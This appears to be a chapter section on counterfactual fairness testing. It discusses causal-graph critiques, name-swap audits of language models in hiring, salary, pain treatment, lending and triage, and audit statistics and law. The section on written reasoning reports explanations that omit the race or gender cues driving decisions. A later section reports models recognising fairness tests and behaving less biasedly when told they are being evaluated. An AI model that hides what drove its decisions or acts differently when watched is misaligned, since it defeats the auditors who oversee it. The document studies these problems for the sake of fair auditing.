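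Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the argument at causal graphs. These graphs assume modularity, which means each arrow represents a separate mechanism that could change without affecting the others. Their analogy is Catholicism. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what being Catholic is, but a causal graph could show them as its effects. The graph would then imply that all Catholics could start going to a Saturday service at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means or its other effects.

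Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same of sex in the Berkeley case. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society, so asking how Berkeley would treat women if as many women as men applied to study mathematics means asking about a society where sex means something else. Kusner and colleagues treat the choice of department as an acceptable path from sex to admission, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann regard the pattern behind that choice as part of the problem. On their view, unequal schooling in the law school graph would likewise be part of what race is, not one of its effects.

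Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, criticise the law school example. They ask which theory of race would allow the change it requires, and conclude that perhaps only a biological theory would, which they reject as scientifically outdated. They describe the test, not quite accurately, as changing an applicant's race while everything else remains the same, whereas Kusner and colleagues recompute whatever depends on race. But Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask how anyone knows what does not depend on race, and the competing graphs show how hard that is to answer.

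Kusner and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that an intervention on race is shorthand for many narrower interventions, each of which may be feasible even if nobody could carry them all out together. Their argument helps only if people can agree on which narrower interventions to include.

The objection does not affect the column test, which only overwrites an entry in a file, and it does not rule out using Fair Add. Kusner and colleagues show that a predictor built only on remainders that are independent of race also satisfies demographic parity, which a school can check without any counterfactual. The school could defend Fair Add on that ground without making any claim about what an applicant would have achieved as a member of another race.

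*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes criteria based on counterfactuals that do not intervene on race. Its results on the law school data suggest that choosing these over counterfactuals that do intervene on race can affect which predictor a school should use.

### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, study perceptions of race, which avoids having to change anyone's race. Their test changes what a decision-maker perceives, for example by changing the name on a job application. The change takes effect when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race, so everything that happened earlier can stay fixed.

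This makes the test well defined and often possible to carry out. Greiner (2006) explains in *Causation and Manipulation, V* that the test needs a specific decision-maker. A jury or a company qualifies, but "the public" does not. A classifier suits the test particularly well, because a tester can run it on both versions of the same file without one run influencing the other.

But the test leaves out everything that happened before the law school learned the applicant's race. By then the grade is already 3.0, so the penalty of 0.4 never enters the comparison. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, accepts that the approach works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for what came before. The law usually excuses an employer for discrimination that reduced an applicant's education. But it may not excuse a university for spending less on women's sports because its female students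 are less interested, since stereotypes probably shaped their interests. A law school could argue that it resembles the employer, but its critics could say that an educational institution should help correct unequal schooling.

In their 2024 paper, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also question whether the perception of a person's race can change without other beliefs about that person changing too. They cite studies in which names associated with Black people led participants to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. If those beliefs are part of perceiving race, a researcher who removes them does not measure the whole effect of that perception.

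The same detail can mean different things in two files that differ only in race. Suppose a prosecutor reads that a Black suspect and a white suspect were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the location unexpected only for the white suspect. Similarly, if discrimination has lowered one group's grades by 0.4, a law school applicant from that group with a grade of 3.0 has the ability of a 3.4 applicant from the other group. Matching applicants on grades therefore makes their abilities unequal.

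Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers who test for discrimination to say which similarities entitle people to equal treatment, and why. For example, charging white suspects more often than Black suspects who have the same number of earlier arrests is evidence of discrimination only if prosecutors should ignore Black people's higher risk of arrest.

Mossé and colleagues defend causal models against the modularity objection by describing race at two levels. They compare race to redness, using the example of a bird trained to peck at red objects. Changing an object from red to blue always means changing its particular shade, such as from crimson to cyan, but it still makes sense to say that redness causes the pecking. In the same way, they argue, changing race means changing some of the features that make it up, so a causal claim about race doesn't require holding all of those features fixed.

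This answers the claim that causal models cannot represent race, but the tester still has to decide which features are part of race. For the applicant with a grade of 3.0, if unequal schooling is part of race, changing race also changes the schooling, and the grades-only prediction rises from 2.7 to 2.9. If race is only what the applicant entered on the form, the prediction stays at 2.7. Mossé and colleagues accept that this choice requires a moral judgement, and under their framework, the tester must state it.

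## Résumé screening by language models: changing only the name

Labour economists were changing the names on job applications before Greiner and Rubin proposed studying perceived race. In a correspondence audit, researchers answer real job advertisements with invented applications, use the names to signal race or sex, and count the replies. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh, and 6.45% of those with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 27% for White names but by only 8% for Black names, and the 8% increase could be due to chance.

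In a later and much larger audit, described in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies. The companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. This gap of 2.1 percentage points varied widely between companies, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women had almost exactly the same average contact rate because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

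A name can also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this with birth records and found that, within each race and sex, résumés with names more common among children of educated mothers did not get more callbacks. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences between individual names of the same race and sex. Human employers therefore seem to respond to the names mainly as signals of race and sex.

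Researchers testing employers for name bias had to send each employer different résumés with randomly assigned names, because an employer would notice the same résumé under two names. With a language model, researchers can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name.

### Fourteen models as hiring managers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 language models. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and gave it the employer, job title, location and date of a real advertisement, followed by one candidate's profile. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to inviting the candidate to a phone interview. To remove most of the randomness, they set the models to always pick the most likely word. They also turned off extended reasoning in the models that have it.

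The study used 6,006 advertisements for entry-level jobs and four pairs of profiles for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a White-coded name and the other a Black-coded name.

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the White-coded profile in 953 pairs and only the Black-coded one in 443. Therefore

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{953+443}{24{,}024}=5.8\%, \qquad \text{net gap}=\frac{953-443}{24{,}024}=2.12\text{ points}.$$

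In the other 94.2% of pairs, both profiles got the same answer. Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores those pairs and asks whether the flips split evenly between the two directions. With $b$ flips in one direction and $c$ in the other, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

If the race associated with the name made no difference on average, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it is about 186.

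This gap is about equal to the one among human employers, for which Kline and colleagues' main estimate is 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues describe the model's gap as larger, but they put the employers' gap at 1.6 points. The two gaps also differ in their practical effect. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of all profiles, so a gap of 2.12 points means that it rejected Black-coded profiles about a quarter more often than White-coded ones.

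None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-coded names. Nine significantly favoured Black-coded names, although two of these results could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested. The table shows five of the 14 models. A positive gap means the model favoured White-coded or male names.

| Model | Only White-coded accepted | Only Black-coded accepted | Flip rate | Net gap, race (points) | Net gap, gender (points) |
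|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 511 | 895 | 5.9% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

The gender test used 48,048 pairs per model and gave a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured men. Ten of the 12 later models in this test favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku did so most strongly, with a gap of 5.80 points.

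Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first trained models not to favour White applicants, overcorrected, and later moved closer to neutral. They did not test this explanation, and only one of their models dates from before 2024. The later models they tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are mostly small and cheap, so the larger ones might behave differently. GPT-oss-120b also accepted 13% of profiles in the race test but 45% in the gender test, a difference that is hard to explain by a change of names.

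### Why flips alone do not show a race effect

Of Llama-3.1-8B's 3,643 flips, 1,460 in each direction cancelled out, and the remaining 723 produced the gap of 3.01 points. The flips that cancelled may have little to do with race. The two full names in each pair can also differ in length, familiarity or associations with class. If the model is close to undecided about a candidate, any of these differences might change its answer. For this reason, *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which studies résumé summaries using 320 first names, treats its race and gender labels as shorthand for what the names signal.

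One way to measure this would be to compare pairs of names of the same race. If swapping one White-coded name for another also flipped 15% of Llama's decisions, that would be the baseline flip rate for any change of name, and only the imbalance between the two directions would be evidence about race. Gao and colleagues have no such pairs, so their net gaps are better evidence of a race effect than their flip rates. Differences between individual names should largely cancel in the net gaps when each list contains many names.

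The flip rate can be misleading because it doesn't measure which names the flips favour. GPT-5.4-mini flipped on more pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo, but its flips split almost evenly between the two directions, and McNemar's statistic is only about 0.6. Gemma-4-31B flipped on fewer than a third as many pairs as GPT-5.4-mini but clearly favoured Black-coded names.

An even split doesn't prove that race is irrelevant either, because GPT-5.4-mini might favour White-coded names for some jobs and Black-coded names for others. Kline and colleagues found a similar pattern with gender in their audit, where some companies favoured men and others favoured women. They detected it by checking whether several jobs at the same company had gaps in the same direction. The four pairs per advertisement would allow a similar check here. If the flips for one advertisement tended to go the same way, race probably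 mattered for that job, even if the average gap across all advertisements was zero.

### Even-handed until the prompt becomes realistic

A model that passes a name test may fail it when the prompt contains more detail. Karvonen and Marks (2025) began *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* with a bare prompt that asked a model to screen real IT résumés. They changed the names to signal race and gender, and added one of four instructions not to discriminate. The gaps in interview rates were close to zero, as in earlier studies.

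The researchers then added the name of a company, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for the open model Mistral Small went from 2 points to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the models and settings, average gaps reached 12 points, and every clear gap favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men.

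Meta's description contained phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the direction of the gaps. But when Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases, gaps of similar size remained.

The effect of one detail also depended on the others. When the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap in the Meta setting disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. For this test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. Test format can matter too, and *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit in which order preferences were comparable in size to the demographic effects.

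The 100 BERT classifiers of McCoy and colleagues also looked alike on one test and differed on another. In résumé screening, though, the test on which the models looked alike was already counterfactual. Changing the name in a bare prompt correctly showed that the name had little average effect there, but couldn't show what effect it would have in a prompt about Meta.

An employer should therefore test a model with the prompt it will use for screening. Karvonen and Marks's prompts were still not fully realistic, because they generally lacked a detailed job description. Adding one might increase or reduce the gaps.

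### What the written reasoning left out

A model's explanations can fail to reveal discrimination that shows up when thousands of pairs are run. In settings where the interview rates clearly differed, Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. They found no explanation that mentioned race or gender.

They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet with its built-in reasoning, in a setting where it gave Black and female candidates interview rates 10 to 11 points higher. For 63 résumés, the decision flipped when the demographic signal changed, and the reasoning never acknowledged that signal. Some of those flips may have been noise, with no influence of race or gender to mention, but noise is a poor explanation for a 10-point gap in one direction.

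Removing the names would not solve the problem either. In another test, Karvonen and Marks left the résumés anonymous and added membership of a college's alumni network. Some versions named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college can also signal prestige or a field of study, so this test alone doesn't prove the models were responding to race.

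### Editing the model instead of the résumé

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer. Karvonen and Marks looked for the part of these activations that represents information about race or gender, and neutralised it.

1. Run the model on artificial examples that differ in race or gender, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result, which gives a direction $u$ of length 1 that separates the groups.
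3. Calculate how far each group's average lies along $u$, and take the midpoint $b$.
4. Whenever the model reads a résumé, move every activation $v$ to that midpoint:

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u.$$

For example, if the averages for the two groups lie at 1 and 5 along $u$, the midpoint is 3. Activations at 1.2 and 4.6 both move to 3, while their components at right angles to $u$ stay the same. The model can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart.

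In the open models, this always reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and typically to below 1 point. It also reduced the gaps for the college networks, even though the directions came from a separate set of artificial examples. That result is the best evidence that the models treated the colleges partly as signals of race.

The method lowered most models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, only slightly. Mistral Small lost 0.1 points and Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. The method requires access to the model's activations, which customers of commercial models usually don't have. The main results are net gaps, so they don't show how many individual decisions still flip.

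### Names or adjectives

Real résumés contain demographic cues besides the name. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. One candidate appears both as "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and as "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Work history, education and skills are identical.

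Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In both roles, every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by $756 to $2,715, or about 1% to 3%.

These versions differ in both the identity line and the descriptive words, so either might explain the gap. To separate them, Keita and colleagues also created two crossed versions of each of 300 résumés. One combined a man's name and pronouns with the words from the female version, and the other did the reverse. The table shows the results for the ordinary recruiter, as a percentage of the average salary for the original female versions.

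| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the descriptions account for the whole gap. An employer might defend paying more for a "technical lead" than for a "people manager", but would find it much harder to defend paying more for "Mr." than for "Mrs." In the senior expert role, only Llama responded significantly to the identity line, while all four models still responded to the descriptions.

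Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini accepted women more often than men, but in this experiment it estimated higher salaries for the male versions. Differences in the descriptions help to explain this, because its estimates no longer favoured men when the descriptions were held fixed. DeepSeek also favoured women for interviews, but here it gave higher salaries to men even when the descriptions were the same. The two studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek, but a model could also favour women in one decision and men in another, so an employer needs to test each decision it delegates.

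Race effects were less consistent. For the ordinary recruiter, Keita and colleagues found significant differences between racial groups of the same gender in 19 of 30 pairwise comparisons for GPT-3.5 but in none for Llama. The versions for each group also listed different affiliations, some of which might be relevant to a job. When the researchers asked four models to identify the candidate's group, the models correctly identified the Black versions almost every time but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. The intended comparison of Black and White candidates may therefore be closer to a comparison of Black candidates with candidates of no stated race.

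### What the law measures

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated tools used for employment decisions. The central figure in such an audit is the impact ratio, which for a tool that accepts or rejects applicants is

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}.$$

The law requires a public summary of the results but sets no minimum passing ratio. The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines issued in 1978, under which a ratio below 0.8 is grounds for suspicion.

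The audits by Gao and colleagues let us compare this ratio directly with the paired test. The ratios below are approximate because they come from rounded acceptance rates.

| Model and test | Flip rate | Net gap (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, race | 5.8% | 2.12 for White-coded names | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, race | 15.2% | 3.01 for Black-coded names | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, race | 7.4% | none detected | 1.00 |
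| Claude 3 Haiku, gender | 10.5% | 5.80 for women | 0.79 |

Only Claude 3 Haiku's ratio falls below four-fifths, and only slightly, but the paired test shows a clear preference in GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama too. The ratio also depends on the share of profiles a tool accepts. If GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted only 10% of profiles and the gap had still been 2.12 percentage points, its ratio would have been about 0.81.

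An audit of real applicants is harder to interpret because the groups contain different people. Suppose a tool would accept 43% of a company's Black applicants and 40% of its White applicants on qualifications alone, but a Black-coded name lowers the chance of acceptance by 3 percentage points. Both groups then have a selection rate of 40%, so the impact ratio is 1. A paired test, which changes only the name, would detect the penalty. The ratio can also be low when names have no effect on the tool's decisions, for example because the tool relies on a proxy such as the applicant's college or because qualifications differ between the groups. A paired test would miss that unequal effect.

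Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), who work for a staffing company, combine both approaches in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They rank artificial candidates before and after adding a signal such as gender, age or disability. In their example, an acceptable share of candidates stayed on the shortlist for every signal, but a measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking gave some borderline results. An audit of the shortlist alone would have missed these. However, even the neutral versions produced a borderline result on one of the measures, so some of the movement may be noise.

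The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more than selection rates. It classes recruitment systems as high-risk, which Gao and colleagues summarise as a duty to assess whether a system conforms to the Act's requirements and to keep monitoring it. These duties were originally set to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The Act does not prescribe a paired test, though a company could use one to look for bias. Whether an assessment would detect reliance on names therefore depends on the tests the company chooses.

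US discrimination law is closer to the paired test. Kline and colleagues note that an employer whose decision to contact someone depends on perceived race or sex engages in disparate treatment, whatever the motive. They are unsure whether an audit alone would win such a case, but think it could help build one. An audit that found equal treatment could also help an employer's defence.

The main test case concerns Workday, whose screening software many large US companies use. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports his allegation that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs. Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, which the judge called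 "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims, a ruling that Sellers (2026) calls a warning to employers in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The ruling does not decide whether the software discriminates.

Mobley's more than 100 rejections can't show whether his race, age or disability caused them, because nobody knows what the software would have done with the same applications from someone else. If the court gave experts access to the software, they could resubmit his applications with only the signals of those traits changed. Without access, researchers can only audit the whole hiring process. Kline and colleagues compared the outside platforms that run companies' hiring websites and found that racial gaps varied little between them, so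 screening software probably did not explain why some companies discriminated more than others. But they sent their applications before language models became common in hiring.

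## Pain treatment, lending and triage: how much the test itself moves the result

In the United States, patients from racial and ethnic minorities receive less pain treatment than White patients. A language model trained on text from that health system might repeat the pattern. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested this by describing a patient in pain, changing only the patient's identity, and asking for a pain rating from 0 to 10 and a decision about opioids.

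Young and Matthews used eight identities, combining four racial groups with two sexes, and treated a White man as the baseline for the other seven. The prompt either stated the identity, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman", or signalled it with a name. They first ran four models on six cases of their own. They then tested 17 models on those six cases in 24 configurations, each of which was one model at one setting, such as with extended reasoning switched on. They also ran most of the configurations on 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public set that a clinician wrote.

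None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correcting for the total number of tests. Six were significant under a weaker correction that counted only the tests within one configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. Four were differences of at most 0.17 points in pain ratings, and two were differences of about 10 percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid.

The configurations differed from each other far more. On the Q-Pain cases with stated identities, one configuration gave the White man the high opioid dose in 6% of its responses, and another did so in 93%. Even with the same model, Gemma 3 12B, a compressed copy on a local computer chose the high dose for him 6% of the time and an uncompressed copy from an online provider 31%. The copies also ran on different software, so compression may not be the reason. The differences between patients did not change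 detectably from one copy to the other, but a hospital that had tested only the local copy would have a poor estimate of how often the online copy recommends the high dose.

### Pairing on the random seed

A language model uses random numbers to choose its words, and a number called the seed determines the sequence of those random numbers. Young and Matthews used the same seed for both patients in a pair, so that a difference between the model's answers was less likely to be due to chance.

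Keeping the seed fixed removed most of the noise for the local copy of Gemma 3. On the six original cases with stated identities, the decision about strong opioids changed 17.9% of the time when only the seed changed, 19.3% when both the patient and the seed changed, and 5.7% when only the patient changed.

Pairing did not help in 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed, where answers changed about as often with the same seed as with different ones. These 11 included every seeded configuration with extended reasoning switched on or set to high effort, possibly because a long chain of reasoning gives two runs many chances to diverge after a small change in the prompt.

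### When no difference was found

A comparison can find no significant difference either because the model treats two patients alike or because the test is too imprecise. An equivalence test helps distinguish these cases. The tester chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and accepts the two patients' results as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within it.

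Young and Matthews set the margin for pain ratings at one point, half the change that earlier researchers considered clinically important. Every rating difference passed. They acknowledge that one point is generous for a test of bias, but 237 of the 238 differences on the Q-Pain cases also passed with a margin of a quarter of a point.

The evidence on opioids is weaker, because on the six original cases the 95% intervals reached from 25 percentage points below the White man's rate to 20 points above it. The first four models might therefore recommend strong opioids much less often to some patients, and this test could easily have missed it. Running each case more often would not have solved the problem, because there were only six cases and the answers to any one case resemble each other. With the 50 Q-Pain cases, 229 of 238 differences in opioid offers were equivalent to zero within 10 points,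 and all were within 16.3 points.

Even a narrow interval can be uninformative if the cases leave little room for the model's answers to vary. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the description, and two of the four models copied it in every response. They removed the rating because a copied number can't differ between patients. In the main test, Llama 3.2 still gave each of the six cases one fixed rating, whoever the patient was. On the Q-Pain cases, nine of 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time. A bias that affects only borderline decisions would hardly show up in such clear-cut cases.

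### What to compare a flip rate with

Gemma's flip rate of 19.3% is only 1.4 percentage points above the noise floor of 17.9%. Noise floors vary too much for an auditor to use one from another study. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a clinical agent repeatedly and found an overall floor of 8.7%, but the floor was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, with no clear relation to the model's size or developer.

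They also worked out how a real effect changes the flip rate. Let $p$ be the probability that a model recommends an opioid for one version of the patient and $q$ the probability for the other. Two runs of the first version disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs of the second with probability $2q(1-q)$. One run of each disagrees with probability

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\big]+(p-q)^2.$$

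The first term on the right is the average of the two floors, and the second is the square of the effect. Suppose that changing the patient's race raises the probability of an opioid from 50% to 60%. The floors are then 50% and 48%, which average 49%, and the 10-point effect adds one percentage point, making the expected flip rate 50%.

An auditor who measures the floor only for the first version would see no excess, since that floor is also 50%. The same would be true if the probability rose from 50% to 100%, so a flip rate no higher than the floor is not evidence of fairness. The expected net gap in the first example is 10 points, which is why Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing the direction of the flips.

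*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) describes ICE-Guard, which tests three kinds of change in invented decisions from ten fields. A demographic swap changes a name or a similar detail. An authority swap changes the source of a claim, for example from JP Morgan's top analyst to a retail investor's blog. A framing swap rewords a fact, for example from "95% of patients survived" to "5% of patients died". Basu and Chakraborty estimated the floor at about 5% from 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym.

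| Swap | Average flip rate, 11 models | Finance | Average without finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 5.8% | 22.6% | 3.9% |
| Framing | 5.0% | 20.4% | 3.3% |
| Demographic | 2.2% | 4.7% | 1.9% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that authority and framing matter much more than demographics. But the averages for authority and framing are close to the floor, and both fall below it when finance is excluded. Finance is clearly above 5% for both swaps, and hiring is too for authority swaps, at 10.9%. Some of the flips in finance may be reasonable, because a professional analyst's opinion could be better evidence than a blog.

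They take the low demographic rates as a sign that developers' safeguards against demographic bias work, but the squared term makes that a weak inference. The floor is also doubtful. Name swaps with no effect should flip decisions about as often as the floor, but these flipped them less than half as often. Perhaps the models reacted to some of the synonyms, or the control pairs contained closer decisions. Repeating the identical prompt on the same cases would give a cleaner floor.

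### Rating applicants or ranking them

Audits of language models have found bias both for and against minority applicants, sometimes in the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) suggests that the form of the question may explain part of this. When 14 models assessed requests for financial help, they favoured minority claimants when rating one request at a time but disadvantaged some minority groups when ranking several side by side.

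Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and triage (deciding which emergency patients need care first). They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using 12 profiles under 40 names for each field. The models rated a profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four applications.

The study's main test, chosen before data collection, was whether the gap between Black-coded and White-coded names in hiring reversed between rating and ranking. The study found no reversal. None of the 36 planned comparisons, covering three fields, four demographic groups and three formats, was significant after correction. In hiring, Black-coded names received ratings 0.047 points higher than White-coded names, about half the 0.090-point advantage Lukk had found for requests for help.

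Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and repeated their analysis on the altered data to find out what their test could detect. In the table, a disparity of 1 would be roughly one place in the ranking.

| Planted disparity | Estimated disparity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
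| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The test reliably detected the two larger planted disparities but not the two smaller ones. The largest ranking penalty in Lukk's data was 0.067 places, so these results alone do not rule out a penalty of that size. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore collected another 12,000 ranked positions in hiring, which put an upper bound of 0.052 places on any penalty for Black-coded names there. The smallest penalties they could reliably detect were 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 in triage, so a penalty of the size Lukk found could still exist in either.

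The order of the list mattered about as much as anything Vohra and Ravikiran measured about the applicants. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, but the uncertainty is too great to say which effect is larger. They rotated the names through the positions, so the order did not distort their comparison. But an employer that always lists applicants alphabetically would give the same surnames the advantage.

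Order can matter much more in other formats. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), twelve models answered questions about social stereotypes by choosing one of three options. Swapping two of the options changed between 0% and 72.6% of a model's choices. The highest rates came from general language models that had to answer with a letter, and most models built to score fixed options stayed below 10%.

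Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a false effect. After they reworded the instructions, applications with Black-coded names averaged 3.01 points and those with White-coded names averaged 3.43. But in this part of the study, the two groups of names were on different applications. The applications with Black-coded names were already rated 0.43 points lower under the original wording, which accounts for the whole gap.

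### When the comparison is visible

In one part of the ranking test, each model saw the same application four times under names from four racial groups. Every model ranked all four equally. The models may have detected the test and masked a preference, so Vohra and Ravikiran also tried four applications from the same racial group that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models ranked those equally too, but they never tied all four applications when the quality varied.

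A tie is the sensible answer when the instructions allow it and the applications are equally good. But if a model declares a tie in every matched set, the test can't show whether race would influence its choice between applications that differ in more than race.

The models also usually identified these matched sets as tests. In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request and asked what its purpose was. In open-ended answers, the models described 89% of the sets that varied race as tests of fairness or bias, and the same share of the sets that varied a hobby. When the applications differed in quality as well as race, the figure was 2%.

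These rates depend heavily on how the question is asked. When given a list of possible purposes, the models chose "fairness test" for 74% of the rankings that contained no demographic comparison, so the list must have suggested the answer. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that a prompt can work well for measuring one model's ability to recognise tests but do little better than chance on another.

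Vohra and Ravikiran can't say whether recognising the test affected the models' rankings, because the models recognised it in the same sets where the applications were identical. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a more direct experiment on bias from a model's own values. Adding a sentence that said the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models.

Lukk's results fit the idea that tests understate bias when models can recognize them. When models divided $10,000 between claimants whose requests differed only in the name, the racial disparity was $36. When the requests also described different situations, it was $121. The models might have recognized the first version as a test, but a model could also split the money equally because the claims were identical.

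The matched pairs in most résumé audits are less prone to this problem, because the model receives only one version at a time. The models' written responses never described a single profile as a fairness test. However, such pairs do not test how a model chooses between several candidates, as recruiters often must.

Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings can test this. Each ranking contains four applications of different quality under names from different groups. Across many rankings, every group appears equally often at each level of quality and in each position. No single prompt contains two matching applications, but averaging over all the rankings still separates the effect of the name from the effect of quality.

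### Different signals of the same race

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of signalling someone's race to a model: a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation, and an explicit statement. They used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice.

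For each prompt, the researchers measured how far the cue moved the answer from the answer without any cue, then correlated these changes across prompts. The correlation was about 0.98 between Black and White users with the same type of cue, but about 0.66 between different types of cue for the same group. The way a prompt signalled race therefore affected the pattern of answers more than which race it signalled.

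Black and White users could get unequal advice even with a correlation of 0.98. If a model suggested a salary exactly $1,000 lower to every Black user than to the matching White user, the correlation would be perfect. Part of the correlation may also come from the form of the cue, since a note such as "User name is Tyrone" adds a similar line to the prompt whatever the name.

Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared the outcomes directly for each combination of three models and three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues produced clearly opposite results for which race the model favoured. An audit using only one cue would have produced a different result from the majority of cues about a third of the time for race and almost a quarter of the time for gender. The majority is only a reference point and may itself be wrong.

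The cues disagree partly because they convey more than race. OLMo 2, one of the three models, never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, yet it showed the largest racial gaps of any model with this dialect, so it was apparently responding to the wording. The comparison with standard English also mixed race with grammar. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, treat names, writing style and stated identity as separate kinds of signal and expect them to give different results.

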